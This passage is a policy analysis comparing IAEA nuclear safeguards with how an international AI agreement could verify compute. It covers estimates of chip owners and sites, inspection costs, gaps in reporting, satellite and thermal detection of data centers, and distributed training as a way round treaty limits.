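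The IAEA counts places rather than operators. If the average operator runs three or four places, which is only a guess, about 325 to 430 organizations run the 1,300. They include utilities, fuel companies, government laboratories and universities. One state-controlled company runs all of South Korea's power reactors, while ten companies, most of them publicly traded utilities, own Japan's. A reactor's operator needs a license no matter who owns the reactor, so the government already knows whom to ask.

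### Counting the owners of AI chips

Buying AI chips generally takes no license, so anyone who wants an equivalent list of AI hardware owners has to estimate it without licensing records. Who would be on the list depends mostly on how much computing power someone can own before they have to declare it.

*Largest AI Data Center*, a repost of an Epoch AI analysis from June 2026, puts the world's AI computing capacity at 20.2 million H100-equivalents at the end of March 2026. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, estimates that capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, it was about 15 million at the end of 2025 and about 45 million in early December 2026.

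If the cut-off were 100,000 H100-equivalents, at least eight owners would have been above it at the end of 2025. Five of them, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, together held 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI. By its figures, the other three were the cloud company CoreWeave with about 852,000 H100-equivalents, xAI (now part of SpaceX) with about 550,000, and Tesla with 120,000.

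Nobody has published a full list of the rest, but the eight leave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents for everyone else, enough for at most 28 more owners of that size, including any in China. The total was therefore between 8 and 36. If the five largest owners have kept their 71% share, the same calculation for December 2026 gives a maximum of about 115. A fixed cut-off can cover more owners each year as the industry grows, even if nobody lowers it to keep up with better algorithms.

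The evidence behind these figures is stronger for some companies than for others. CoreWeave publishes GPU counts and power capacity, so Epoch's 90% range for it is narrow, at 811,000 to 866,000. For most others, Epoch works from chipmakers' revenue, analysts' estimates and press reports. It treats all Chinese customers as one group.

Sites are easier to see than owners, because satellites can photograph a site's cooling equipment. Epoch AI lists 99 large AI data centers, with 15.7 gigawatts of combined capacity for computing equipment. About 20 were still under construction in mid-November, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*. Epoch AI estimates that its list covered 46% of the world's AI compute on 3 December 2026, with a 90% range of 30% to 79%.

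A site with 100,000 H100-equivalents needs 80 to 130 megawatts for its servers, judging by two of the largest sites on the list. If about 50 of the listed sites are that big, dividing 50 by the low and high ends of Epoch's range for its coverage gives 60 to 170 such sites worldwide. The lower end is more likely because the sites Epoch has missed are probably smaller than the ones it has found.

Estimates are much rougher at a cut-off of 1,000. Epoch has a separate database of more than 500 GPU clusters, which for recent years includes those equivalent to at least 1,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters Documentation* (2025) estimates that the database covered only 10–20% of such clusters by computing power in early 2025. Scaling up gives 2,500 to 5,000 clusters, which could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. This range may be too high because the database includes old and planned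 systems and misses many large Google and Amazon clusters. However, small clusters attract less publicity than large ones, which would bias the estimate downwards.

Scher and colleagues propose a registration threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, but nobody seems to have counted how many owners would meet it. A server with eight Nvidia B200 chips is equivalent to about 18 H100s, so a university department that bought one would have to register it. If 1% of the world's AI compute is in clusters averaging 32 H100-equivalents, there are about 14,000 such clusters.

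| Cut-off (H100-equivalents) | Owners | Sites or clusters | Operations in 90 days by an owner just below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | At least 8, at most about 115 | 60–170 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 1,000 | Probably hundreds, possibly thousands | 2,500–5,000, very roughly | 3 × 10^24 |
| 16 | Probably thousands | 14,000 or more | 5 × 10^22 |

The last column assumes 40% utilization. Only the lowest cut-off would require declarations from every owner who could break the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 operations within 90 days. Under the highest cut-off, an owner could exceed the limit 300-fold without having to declare any chips.

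### The cost of inspecting them

At the IAEA's average of 11 days per place, inspecting 170 large sites would take fewer than 2,000 inspector-days a year, about an eighth of the agency's current total. Inspecting 5,000 clusters would take about 54,000 days, or four times the current total. Inspecting 14,000 would take about 150,000 days and cost some €1.7 billion at the IAEA's rate.

That is ten times the IAEA's safeguards budget, but small by the standards of the AI industry. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the capital cost of that one Texas campus at $31.2 billion. Recruiting inspectors would be harder than funding them. If each spent 100 days a year in the field, the inspectorate would need 1,500 of them, all able to understand what they saw in a data center.

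Sealing each server between visits would add to the work. A data center with 100,000 chips in eight-chip servers would need 12,500 seals, about half as many as the IAEA checked worldwide in 2025. If an agreement also required two inspectors on duty around the clock at each of 170 sites, inspectors would have to work about 372,000 eight-hour shifts a year. A high cut-off reduces the number of sites, but inspecting them could still take a lot of work.

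### Who operates a data center

A reactor has a clear operator. One organization holds the license, employs the people who load the fuel, and keeps the records. Nuclear accounting is based on who possesses the material, which avoids most arguments about ownership. For example, an enrichment plant accounts for all the uranium it holds, even though much of it often belongs to the power companies that sent it there.

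In a data center, one company may own the chips, another may look after them and a third may decide what they do. The power supply, building, machines and cables can each have a different owner, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Who Owns What Inside an AI Data Center (And How to Tell)* (2026).

The Abilene campus shows how many companies can be involved in a single site. Lancium finds the land and supplies the power infrastructure, and Crusoe builds the data center (Robb 2025, *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory*). Crusoe formed a $3.4 billion joint venture for the first phase with two investment firms, Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure. JPMorgan lent $2.3 billion (Commercial Observer, *JP Morgan Chase Supplies $2.3B for Texas Data Center Project*). Oracle leases the buildings for 15 years, pays for the chips and rents them to OpenAI (Siegler).

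Krawec's proposed hardware report would come from "the AI developer or the data center operator". At Abilene, OpenAI is the developer, and Crusoe and Oracle could each claim or deny being the operator. Crusoe knows the buildings, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI chooses what to train. Any treaty would have to define more precisely who must declare the hardware.

The boundary of the site is also unclear. In March 2026, Crusoe said it would build two more data center buildings and a power plant for Microsoft next door, on the same tract of land (Fortune, 2026). Epoch treats nearby buildings as one data center if they share a hardware owner or a facility operator, with 10 km as a rough limit. By that definition, the two projects could be one site, with Crusoe as the shared operator, but an inspector looking for Oracle's chips would count two sites. Under the Additional Protocol, the state draws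 the boundary of each nuclear site in its design information, and an AI agreement would need a similar rule. Otherwise, an operator could tell inspectors that the building they wanted to see belonged in someone else's declaration.

### The parties behind one chip

Financing can give several more parties a stake in the hardware. tEDmag's *Apollo Backs $5.4B Valor and xAI Data Center Transaction* describes a fund run by Valor Equity Partners that bought $5.4 billion of computing equipment, including Nvidia GB200 chips, and leased it to a subsidiary of xAI. Funds managed by Apollo, a large asset manager, led $3.5 billion of the financing. Nvidia also invested in the Valor fund, so it has a financial interest in chips it has already sold.

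SpaceX has since started renting out GPUs to other AI companies. In May 2026 it agreed to give Anthropic access to about 325,000 GPUs in its Colossus data centers, and it later agreed to provide Google with about 110,000, according to Fortune (2026). Suppose Anthropic rents one of the chips in the Valor deal. Anthropic might use it to answer a question from someone in Germany who reaches Claude through a software company in Ireland.

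| Party | What it probably knows | What it would have to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Lender | Which equipment secures the loan | Where each chip is today |
| Leasing fund | Chip models, purchase records and the terms of the lease | What the chips are doing |
| Building landlord, if separate | Each tenant's floor space, power and cooling | How many chips a tenant has installed |
| Cloud provider | Serial numbers, locations, running hours and the customer's name | What the customer's code computes |
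| Tenant | Its models, training runs and data | The serial numbers of the chips |
| Reseller | Its customers' accounts and usage | Which chips did the work |
| End user | Their own requests | Which chips answered, and in which country |

All seven could answer honestly and the state could still lack a complete declaration. Most of what an inspector needs is held by the cloud provider, which can say which chips ran and for how long, and the tenant, which can say what they ran. An agreement could require the company in physical possession to declare the chips and the tenant to declare their use, with a contract number linking the two declarations. Inspectors could then look for rentals that appeared in only one of them, much as the IAEA compares a shipper's figures with a receiver's.

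A bank that has accepted chips as collateral loses money if they disappear, so it has its own reason to want a reliable list of them. That list might be useful to inspectors because the cloud provider did not write it. Chips bought without a loan would have no such record.

Longer rental chains make it easier to leave chips undeclared by accident. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents some computing power from smaller cloud companies and rents it out to its own customers. Both companies might declare the same chips, or each might assume that the other had declared them. Serial numbers would reveal chips declared twice, but not chips that neither company declared.

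National borders make responsibility harder to divide. In the model safeguards agreement, a state answers for nuclear material in its territory, under its jurisdiction, or under its control anywhere. For AI, a data center in Malaysia might hold chips that a Singaporean company owns and rents to a Chinese developer. Malaysia can require the data center to list the chips, but the records of what they trained may be in China. If China declares only hardware on its own soil, both countries can make truthful declarations that omit the training run, since Malaysia may not know it took place.

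US export controls still allowed such rentals in early 2026, according to Epoch, which names ByteDance as an Oracle customer. A treaty could cover them by requiring the state where the hardware is located to declare it and the tenant's home state to declare how it is used, but only if both states had joined.

### How quickly a declaration goes out of date

American regulators first license a power reactor for 40 years, and renewals can extend that to 80, so an inspector could deal with the same operator at the same site for an entire career.

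CoreWeave had 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023 and 250,000 at the end of 2024. Epoch estimates that it had about 497,000 in service at the end of 2025, so roughly half of those had arrived that year. Epoch assumes that CoreWeave retired about half of its 2022 fleet during 2023.

The Additional Protocol's reporting schedule reflects the slower pace of the nuclear industry. States update most of their declarations by 15 May each year to cover the previous calendar year. They report exports of listed equipment within 60 days of the end of each quarter. Under the older part of safeguards, which relies on measuring nuclear material, states report changes in that material within 30 days of the end of each month.

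If the stock of AI chips grows 3.3-fold a year and nobody retires any, the share of today's computing power that an old declaration still covers is:

**Share covered = 1 ÷ 3.3^(age of the information in years)**

The information in a declaration for 31 December 2025 would be 135 days old when the state filed it in May 2026, and 500 days old when the next declaration arrived.

| Reporting rule | Share covered on the filing date | Share covered just before the next filing |
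|---|---|---|
| Yearly, by 15 May | 64% | 19% |
| Quarterly, within 60 days | 82% | 61% |
| Monthly, within 30 days | 91% | 82% |

An honest state that followed the Protocol's yearly timetable would, at worst, have declared less than a fifth of its computing power. An inspector could not tell that gap from deliberate concealment without asking about almost every chip.

Computing capacity at individual sites changes in jumps. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene had 255,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and the same number on 15 May. About a week later, two more buildings came into service, doubling the total. By 1 November the campus had 1,019,000, four times the figure in a yearly declaration. Nobody would have broken a reporting rule, because the next declaration would not be due for another six months. At 40% utilization, the additional 764,000 could do about 2.4 × 10^27 operations in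 90 days.

Tenants can change faster still, because cloud companies rent many chips by the hour. A provider that rented out 10,000 chips in eight-chip servers, for an average of three days at a time, would have about 152,000 rentals a year. Large customers sign longer contracts, but these can also end quickly. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX runs until May 2029, but either side can leave with 90 days' notice, according to Live in the Future. Hundreds of thousands of GPUs could therefore pass to a new user before the old one appeared in a yearly declaration.

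More frequent reporting is a realistic remedy. Cloud companies already record every rental for billing, and a government could require them to supply those records automatically. The up-to-date register in Scher and colleagues' draft would avoid most of the delay in the table. Frequent reporting is easier for AI hardware than for nuclear material, because operators can check what they have without stopping a plant to weigh material.

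Some chips would still go undeclared if only data centers had to report. Epoch notes that Nvidia records a sale when it delivers hardware to its immediate customer, which may be a server assembler. Weeks or months can pass before the chips are running in a data center. Nvidia itself held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025. To cover these chips, factories, assemblers and warehouses would have to report as well.

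### Declarations from the largest owners only

The strongest reason for optimism about declarations is that a few companies own most of the hardware. The five largest owners' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025. All five are American, with audited accounts and large legal departments. The US government could therefore learn about most of the world's AI chips by requiring declarations from five companies, whereas the IAEA deals with hundreds of operators. A cut-off that applied to owners instead of buildings would also cover the many small sites these companies run.

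The five forms would not show who was using the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power the leading AI developers used at the end of 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
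| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

Together they used about 6.1 million, or roughly 40% of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so two of the three largest users would hardly appear in a declaration by owners. Google would appear, but outsiders cannot tell how it divides its chips between its AI laboratory, its cloud customers and products such as search, which is why the range for Google DeepMind is so wide. The forms would therefore have to ask about large tenants as well as chips. This would be manageable because only a few tenants use hundreds of thousands of chips.

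Owners below a high cut-off are a more serious problem. Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and smaller cloud companies in Asia. A rule that covered only the largest owners would leave out many of the businesses through which chips have been smuggled. It would also make a US-Chinese agreement lopsided, because five companies would declare most American computing power, while there is no public breakdown of who owns China's.

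Owners could also avoid declaring by splitting their chips among separate legal entities. Valor's fund shows that it is already normal to put billions of dollars of chips in such an entity. If the cut-off were 100,000 chips, a company with 400,000 could divide them equally among five entities and declare nothing. To prevent this, the rule would have to count all chips under common control together. Governments would then need to know who ultimately controls each fund and subsidiary, which tax authorities often struggle to establish.

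The IAEA's original small quantities protocol, from 1974, excused states from giving the agency an initial report of their nuclear material and suspended its right to inspect them. In 2005 the IAEA Board decided that this was a weakness and approved a revised text, which restored the reporting requirement and the right to inspect. Thirteen states still had the old version in mid-2025, and the IAEA no longer draws any safeguards conclusion about them. An AI agreement could copy the revised version by requiring full declarations from the largest owners and tenants and a short form from smaller ones, with a right to visit both.

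## Finding hardware that was never declared

The Additional Protocol's main purpose is to reveal what a state has left out of its declarations. A secret site has no entry to check, so inspectors look for traces of nuclear work, the most useful of which is dust.

### Swipes and single particles

Environmental sampling began in Iraq, where inspectors could not take ordinary samples from a plant ruined by bombing. According to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*, they wiped the wreckage with cotton towels instead and found uranium of every grade from depleted to highly enriched. The IAEA made the method a regular inspection measure in 1996.

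Inspectors open a sealed kit at the site, put on clean gloves and wipe surfaces with six to ten cotton cloths. The cloths go to a clean laboratory in Austria, which removes the country's name from the samples and shares the analysis with partner laboratories. The IAEA's *How Environmental Sampling Helps Verify the Peaceful Use of Nuclear* puts the detection limit below a trillionth of a gram. A grain of uranium oxide one micrometer across weighs about six trillionths of a gram.

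Bulk analysis measures everything on a cloth together, while particle analysis measures the isotopes in individual grains. Suppose a cloth holds 1,000 equal grains of uranium, 999 of them natural and one enriched to 60% uranium-235. Bulk analysis would give an average of 0.76%, barely above the natural 0.7%, but particle analysis can pick out the single grain that must have come from an enrichment plant. It can also show whether the material has been in a reactor and how old it is.

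Uranium dust is hard to remove. In 2003 Iran let inspectors take swipe samples at a Kalaye Electric Company workshop in Tehran only after renovating it, and the samples still contained enriched uranium. Iran then admitted that it had tested centrifuges there.

In 2019 and 2020 the IAEA used complementary access to sample three undeclared Iranian locations, and it found man-made uranium particles at all three. The agency assessed that one of them, Varamin, was a pilot plant for processing uranium between 1999 and 2003, so the particles were still detectable about 17 years after the work ended.

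Inspectors cannot tell from a uranium particle alone how it reached a site. When they found highly enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant in 2003, Iran said the particles had come in on imported second-hand centrifuge parts, and later evidence mostly supported this.

### What computing leaves behind

A swipe sample from a server rack would look the same whether the chips had trained a prohibited model or run a shop's website. The heat from a training run dissipates within hours, and the owner can encrypt or delete the resulting file. If the chips are removed, all that remains is a room with a strong power supply and good cooling.

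Some evidence lasts, such as electricity bills, sales records, old satellite images and staff memories. Other people hold much of it, so the operator cannot simply erase it. But it is far less specific than an isotope ratio. An old bill may show that a building used 10 MW for a year without showing whether the power went to AI, bitcoin mining or refrigeration.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) distinguishes unauthorized data centers from unauthorized AI development, two violations that inspectors might look for. Most of the lasting evidence concerns the data centers, so an inspectorate would have to find the hardware while it was still there.

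### How undeclared nuclear sites came to light

Swipe samples can confirm a suspicion, but inspectors first need to know which building to sample. According to Baker, national intelligence agencies volunteer tips to the IAEA, which combines them with its own more limited information to identify suspect sites. The best-known cases fit this description, although one tip came from an exile group.

| Site | What first drew attention to it | What inspectors could then do |
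|---|---|---|
| Yongbyon, North Korea, 1992–93 | Samples that did not match the declared plutonium, then US satellite photographs of two suspected waste stores | North Korea refused access to the stores |
| Natanz, Iran, 2002 | An Iranian exile group | Visited in February 2003 |
| Dair Alzour, Syria, 2007–08 | Israeli and US intelligence, made public after Israel had bombed the site | Found uranium particles on the only visit Syria allowed |
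| Fordow, Iran, 2009 | US, British and French intelligence; Iran declared the site days before they went public | Visited the following month |
| Turquzabad, Iran, 2018 | Israel's prime minister, in a speech at the United Nations | Found uranium particles in 2019 |

North Korea was the only case in which the IAEA's own work produced the first lead, and even there the agency needed American photographs to trace the discrepancy it had found to a location.

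Baker (2023) found no known major failure in states that had both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. The older safeguards had repeatedly missed undeclared facilities, though each of the weapons programs involved was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. The record is encouraging, but it would not include undiscovered failures, and states with something to hide may be less willing to accept the Protocol.

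An AI inspectorate would probably depend on intelligence agencies at least as much as the IAEA does. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that these agencies develop their own means of monitoring AI compute. But a US tip about a Chinese data center would come from a rival with other reasons to want to see inside the building, so the inspectorate would need some way to test the tip before acting on it. The IAEA can check tips about nuclear sites against commercial satellite images, of which it acquired 1,768 in 2023.

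### Measuring a data center from orbit

A Huawei campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is a good test of what outsiders can learn this way. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing power for Epoch AI. In outline, the calculation is:

**Computing power ≈ (server power the cooling can support × share of racks filled ÷ power per chip) × speed per chip**

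The campus has three zones of almost identical three-story buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded one zone because its buildings had too few cooling towers for AI servers, which can be more than ten times as power-dense as the industry average. That left four finished buildings, which they estimated could support 286 MW of servers, based on the type, size and number of their cooling units.

Satellite images suggested that three of the four buildings were in operation. One image showed what appeared to be water vapor above a cooling tower. In another, cooling fans had colored "ghosts", which appear when something moves between the moments when a satellite records each color.

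Cooling equipment shows only how much a building could hold, so Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates actual use from the area's reported rack occupancy of about 76%, which gives 170 MW for the three working buildings. It infers the chip types from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that chips go into service four months after they are sold. The resulting estimate is about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

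The top of that range is almost four times the bottom. The difference is 105,000 H100-equivalents, which could do about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days at 40% utilization, or 300 times the limit on a training run in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Inspectors could use such an estimate to show that a declaration of 10,000 chips at Horinger was false, but not to distinguish 70,000 chips from 90,000.

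Horinger was also never secret. Construction began with an official ceremony in October 2023, and a local government notice helped Epoch AI date one of the buildings. Finding an unannounced site is harder, though Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs and found only two sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

*Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), covers sites of at least 50 to 100 MW. FAS, a research organization with long experience of nuclear imagery, concludes that ordinary satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch because many of these sites look like any other large industrial building. The power estimate it gives as an example is about as imprecise as the one for Horinger. Epoch AI's method gave 200 to 500 MW for xAI's Colossus in Memphis,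 against a published figure of 300 MW.

Images are better for checking what a company has announced than for finding undeclared hardware. In April 2025 the developer of a data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, reported that its steel structures were complete. An image from 18 days earlier shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August.

Searching a whole country would be expensive but possible. FAS gives image prices from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer. Even at $15, one pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometers would cost $144 million, not much less than the IAEA's annual safeguards budget. Free images with ten-meter resolution can show a large construction site, so analysts could start with those and buy sharper ones only for places that looked interesting.

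### Infrared images

Thermal images can help distinguish a working data center from an empty shell. Scher and Thiergart suggest looking for buildings that stay within a narrow temperature range all day because their chips run constantly. They thought governments could start doing this within a year.

Thermal satellite images have since become easier to buy. In June 2026 the British company SatVu began selling images from a satellite that resolves heat sources 3.5 meters across, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). Nobody appears to have published a test of how reliably AI data centers can be identified from such images. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* describes an earlier SatVu image, at the same resolution, of a 700 MW bitcoin mine. The heat was easy to see, but an AI data center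 of that size might have looked much the same.

### When a building stops standing out

Koopmanschap and Barten work out how these clues weaken as sites get smaller. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents draws about 10 MW and fits into roughly 2,000 square meters, but it needs rows of cooling towers or large chillers, which is unusual for such a small building. Only 3% of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones.

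| Size (H100-equivalents) | Power | Visible cooling | Data centers at least this large, 2023 estimate | Operations in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 335–1,325 | 3 × 10^25 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 | 3 × 10^24 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 10,000–30,000 | 3 × 10^23 |

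Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. This threshold comes from a single open study, in which an image classifier recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below. Intelligence agencies may do better. The threshold also holds only if nobody has tried to hide the building.

A cluster too small for satellites to detect reliably could reach the draft treaty's limit on training runs. About 320 H100s could reach that limit, 10^24 operations, in 90 days. At 1.4 kW each, they would draw about 450 kW, less than a twentieth of the power at which satellite detection becomes reliable.

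Less efficient chips are easier to find because they use more electricity for the same amount of computing. The Huawei servers at Horinger use about 2.1 kW per H100-equivalent, so a 10 MW site with the same chips would hold only about 4,800 H100-equivalents. If China had to rely on its own chips, outsiders could detect somewhat smaller amounts of computing power there than in the United States.

Grid records also tend to miss small sites. A 100 kW data center would be hard to pick out among millions of ordinary commercial customers. A data center's demand stays high around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much less at night, but cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories also have flat demand. US energy statisticians have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. Inspectors would also need to get the records from utilities, and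 a government with a secret site could tell the utilities not to cooperate.

### Sales records and open sources

Sales records can help trace hardware regardless of the size of the building that houses it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could attribute 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million H100-equivalents to a particular company. Of the remaining 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners.

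Knowing who owns AI hardware doesn't reveal where it is. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI's map of individual sites covered about 15% of the AI compute that chipmakers had delivered by November 2025. A year later, Epoch put the map's coverage at 46%. This small research group had roughly tripled its coverage using permits, company statements and purchased images, without any legal power to demand information.

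Inspectors with such powers could also question the suppliers of other equipment. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a data center needs many specialized components besides chips, and that suppliers' documents could reveal undeclared sites. If a company bought cooling equipment for 20 MW of servers but declared only 5 MW, inspectors would have reason to ask where the rest of the equipment went.

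The public can also notice signs of undeclared hardware. In 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus data center, although the company had been offered permits for only 15. It removed the extra turbines after complaints. This kind of evidence is most plentiful where local governments publish permits and residents can safely complain.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to estimate how much hardware would escape all of these methods together. It estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* quotes a more detailed estimate that if China began a competent diversion effort a year before a deal, it could acquire between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence.

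That would be 45,000 to 630,000 of the roughly 45 million H100-equivalents in the world in December 2026. The estimate is a judgment, and the group writes that its members had different intuitions about it. But even 45,000 would be enough for 140 training runs every three months at the draft treaty's limit.

### Staff, interviews and hiring

People are a better source than images when a site is small, because a technician knows what is in the racks even if nothing about the building reveals it from above. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes secure, anonymous channels for reporting secret projects, and interviews with researchers and people close to them. Intelligence agencies could also identify the people most likely to do restricted work and look for unusual hiring or chip rentals.

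The chance that someone reports a secret project depends heavily on how many people know about it. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year would be 18% with 20 people and 95% with 300. The real rate is unknown, and it would be lower in a country where informants risk prison or worse.

Interviews would need a new legal basis, since the Additional Protocol gives inspectors no explicit right to question staff. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* also suggests funding research into lie detection as an extra layer of screening. Lie detection would have to become very accurate to be useful. If 20 of 5,000 researchers knew about a secret project and a test was right 90% of the time, it would flag 18 of the 20 and 498 innocent people.

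The same paper describes AI research as harder to detect than past programs for weapons of mass destruction, partly because the research needs relatively few chips. A secret enrichment program, by contrast, needs uranium, centrifuge workshops and chemical plants, and each creates another chance of detection by informants or satellites.

### Training across many sites

Size limits matter more because a large training run does not have to happen in one large building. Developers normally keep the chips together because the chips exchange data at every step, but newer methods let groups of chips work separately for many steps before exchanging compressed updates.

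Import AI (2025), a newsletter about AI research, reports that Google DeepMind tested one such method on models with 35 million to 4 billion parameters, which scored about as well as conventionally trained ones. With the usual 20 tokens of training text per parameter, the largest would have taken about 2 × 10^21 operations to train, or 0.2% of the draft treaty's limit. In late 2024, the company Prime Intellect trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, using machines on three continents. That comes to about 6 × 10^22 operations, or 6% of the limit.

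These results don't show that the method would work for a frontier model. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore used a simulator to extrapolate from published experiments to untested sizes. It concluded that MIRI's own draft treaty had a gap. The draft banned training across unregistered clusters, but each cluster could be too small to need registering, and an owner whose cluster was discovered could deny that it was part of anything larger.

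MIRI has since changed the definition so that any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the total for sixteen H100s, must also be registered. The definition now covers the sixteen H200s that could run Kimi K3. In the simulation, the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and multiplies the number of sites needed by five. MIRI thinks an operation with tens of thousands of sites, each needing visits from technicians, would almost certainly be discovered.

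That seems right for a frontier-scale run, but a run just above the treaty's limit would need far fewer sites, so far fewer people would know about it. Better algorithms will also keep reducing the number of sites needed for a given capability. For small clusters, *Verifying International Agreements on AI* rates whistleblowers and tracking chips from the factory as more promising than inspecting suspect buildings.

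### Access to a private data center

Once a tip or an image leads inspectors to a building, they have to go inside. At an undeclared location, the Additional Protocol has them start with environmental samples. If the results do not resolve the question, they may also look around, measure radiation and use other methods that the state agrees to. An AI agreement could not copy this sequence, because inspectors would learn nothing about computing from samples. They would need to enter every room, trace the power cables, open servers and identify the chips from the start.

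Inspectors could open a random sample of servers rather than every one. If 5% of the servers in a building contained AI chips, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. Inspectors also would not have to read anything stored on the machines, since a large enough group of undeclared chips would be a violation regardless of what the chips had computed. These limits should make access easier for companies to accept, especially where several tenants share a building and only one is under suspicion.

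The owner may still refuse. Under the 2006 law that implements the Protocol in the United States, the government can then ask a judge for an administrative search warrant. An AI agreement would need similar laws in each country, and the courts would have to act quickly, because chips could be removed during a week's delay, while uranium dust would still be there. Inspectors would want someone watching the exits from the moment they gave notice.

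They could also visit only a small fraction of possible sites. World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports on verification activities in 2018* counts 183 complementary access visits that year, out of 3,011 inspections and other checks in the field. At that rate, visiting 1,325 data centers above 10 MW would take seven years, and 30,000 smaller ones more than 160. MIRI's proposed treaty would let the United States and China, as members of its Executive Council, inspect sites they suspected or chose at random. Random visits might deter some cheating, but with so many buildings, most discoveries would have to start with a tip.

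A government can also refuse on its own behalf, particularly if the building belongs to its armed forces. When the IAEA asked to see two suspected nuclear waste stores in North Korea in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT. Inspectors already had samples from Yongbyon showing that North Korea's plutonium declaration was wrong. If a state turned inspectors away from a suspected data center, the other parties might have only a satellite image and an informant's report, and they would have to decide whether that justified ending the agreement.

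## Which AI agreements hardware declarations could verify

How much a suspicious building matters depends on the agreement's terms. Fifty thousand undeclared chips could by themselves violate a cap on chip ownership. They would be grounds for suspicion under a limit on training runs, and might be irrelevant under a rule requiring companies to test their models before release.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* divides verification into four tasks: confirming that declared work took place as described, that it followed the rules, that no undeclared work took place in known data centers, and that there are no hidden data centers. An agreement that covers all large-scale development and use of AI needs all four, but a narrower one needs fewer.

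| Rule | What a state declares | What hardware data can confirm | What else inspectors need | How a violation would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on chips owned | Each large cluster's owner, location and chip types | The number of chips at declared sites | A search for undeclared clusters | Extra chips, or a site missing from the register |
| Cap on the size of training runs | Clusters, and the operations in each large run | The most a site could have computed | Chip-hour accounting, re-runs of declared work, and the same search | Unexplained chip-hours or a failed re-run |
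| Halt to frontier training | Clusters, and which of them are off | That chips are off | Checks for training wherever chips stay on, and the same search | Power use at a closed site, or signs of training at an open one |
| Safety tests before release | The model and its test results | Very little | Access to the model, and proof that the released version is the tested one | A model in use with no test on record |
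| Limits on who may hold a model | Every holder of the weights | Which declared sites could run the model | Security inspections and informants | A copy turns up, or someone reports one |

### A cap on chips owned

Hardware declarations are best suited to verifying a cap on chip ownership. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* points out that this requires only a declaration of who owns what and a search for large undeclared clusters. The cap applies regardless of how the chips are used, so the verifier does not have to estimate utilization.

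The closest nuclear precedent is the series of treaties in which Washington and Moscow limited their own arsenals. Baker explains that under some of them, each side reported the number, types and locations of its restricted weapons. The other side checked these reports with satellites and on-site inspections, which mostly involved simple measurements. Baker found no known major failure in the strongest of these systems. Scher and colleagues cite an older example, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, whose members exchanged inventories of their largest warships and notified one another when they replaced one.

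A cap can also tolerate some error. Suppose the United States and China each agreed to own no more than 20 million H100-equivalents. If China could hide between 45,000 and 630,000, as the AI Futures Project's estimate implies, it could exceed the cap by 0.2% to 3%, which would hardly change the balance between the two countries. Scher and colleagues object that "risk derives from the absolute number of unmonitored chips". They are right about their own treaty, since 45,000 chips are more than enough for a banned training run, but the percentage matters more for an ownership cap.

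Such a cap might slow a race to buy hardware, but it would not stop either country from building any particular model. At 40% utilization, 20 million H100s could do about 6 × 10^28 operations in 90 days, roughly 60,000 times the draft treaty's limit on a training run.

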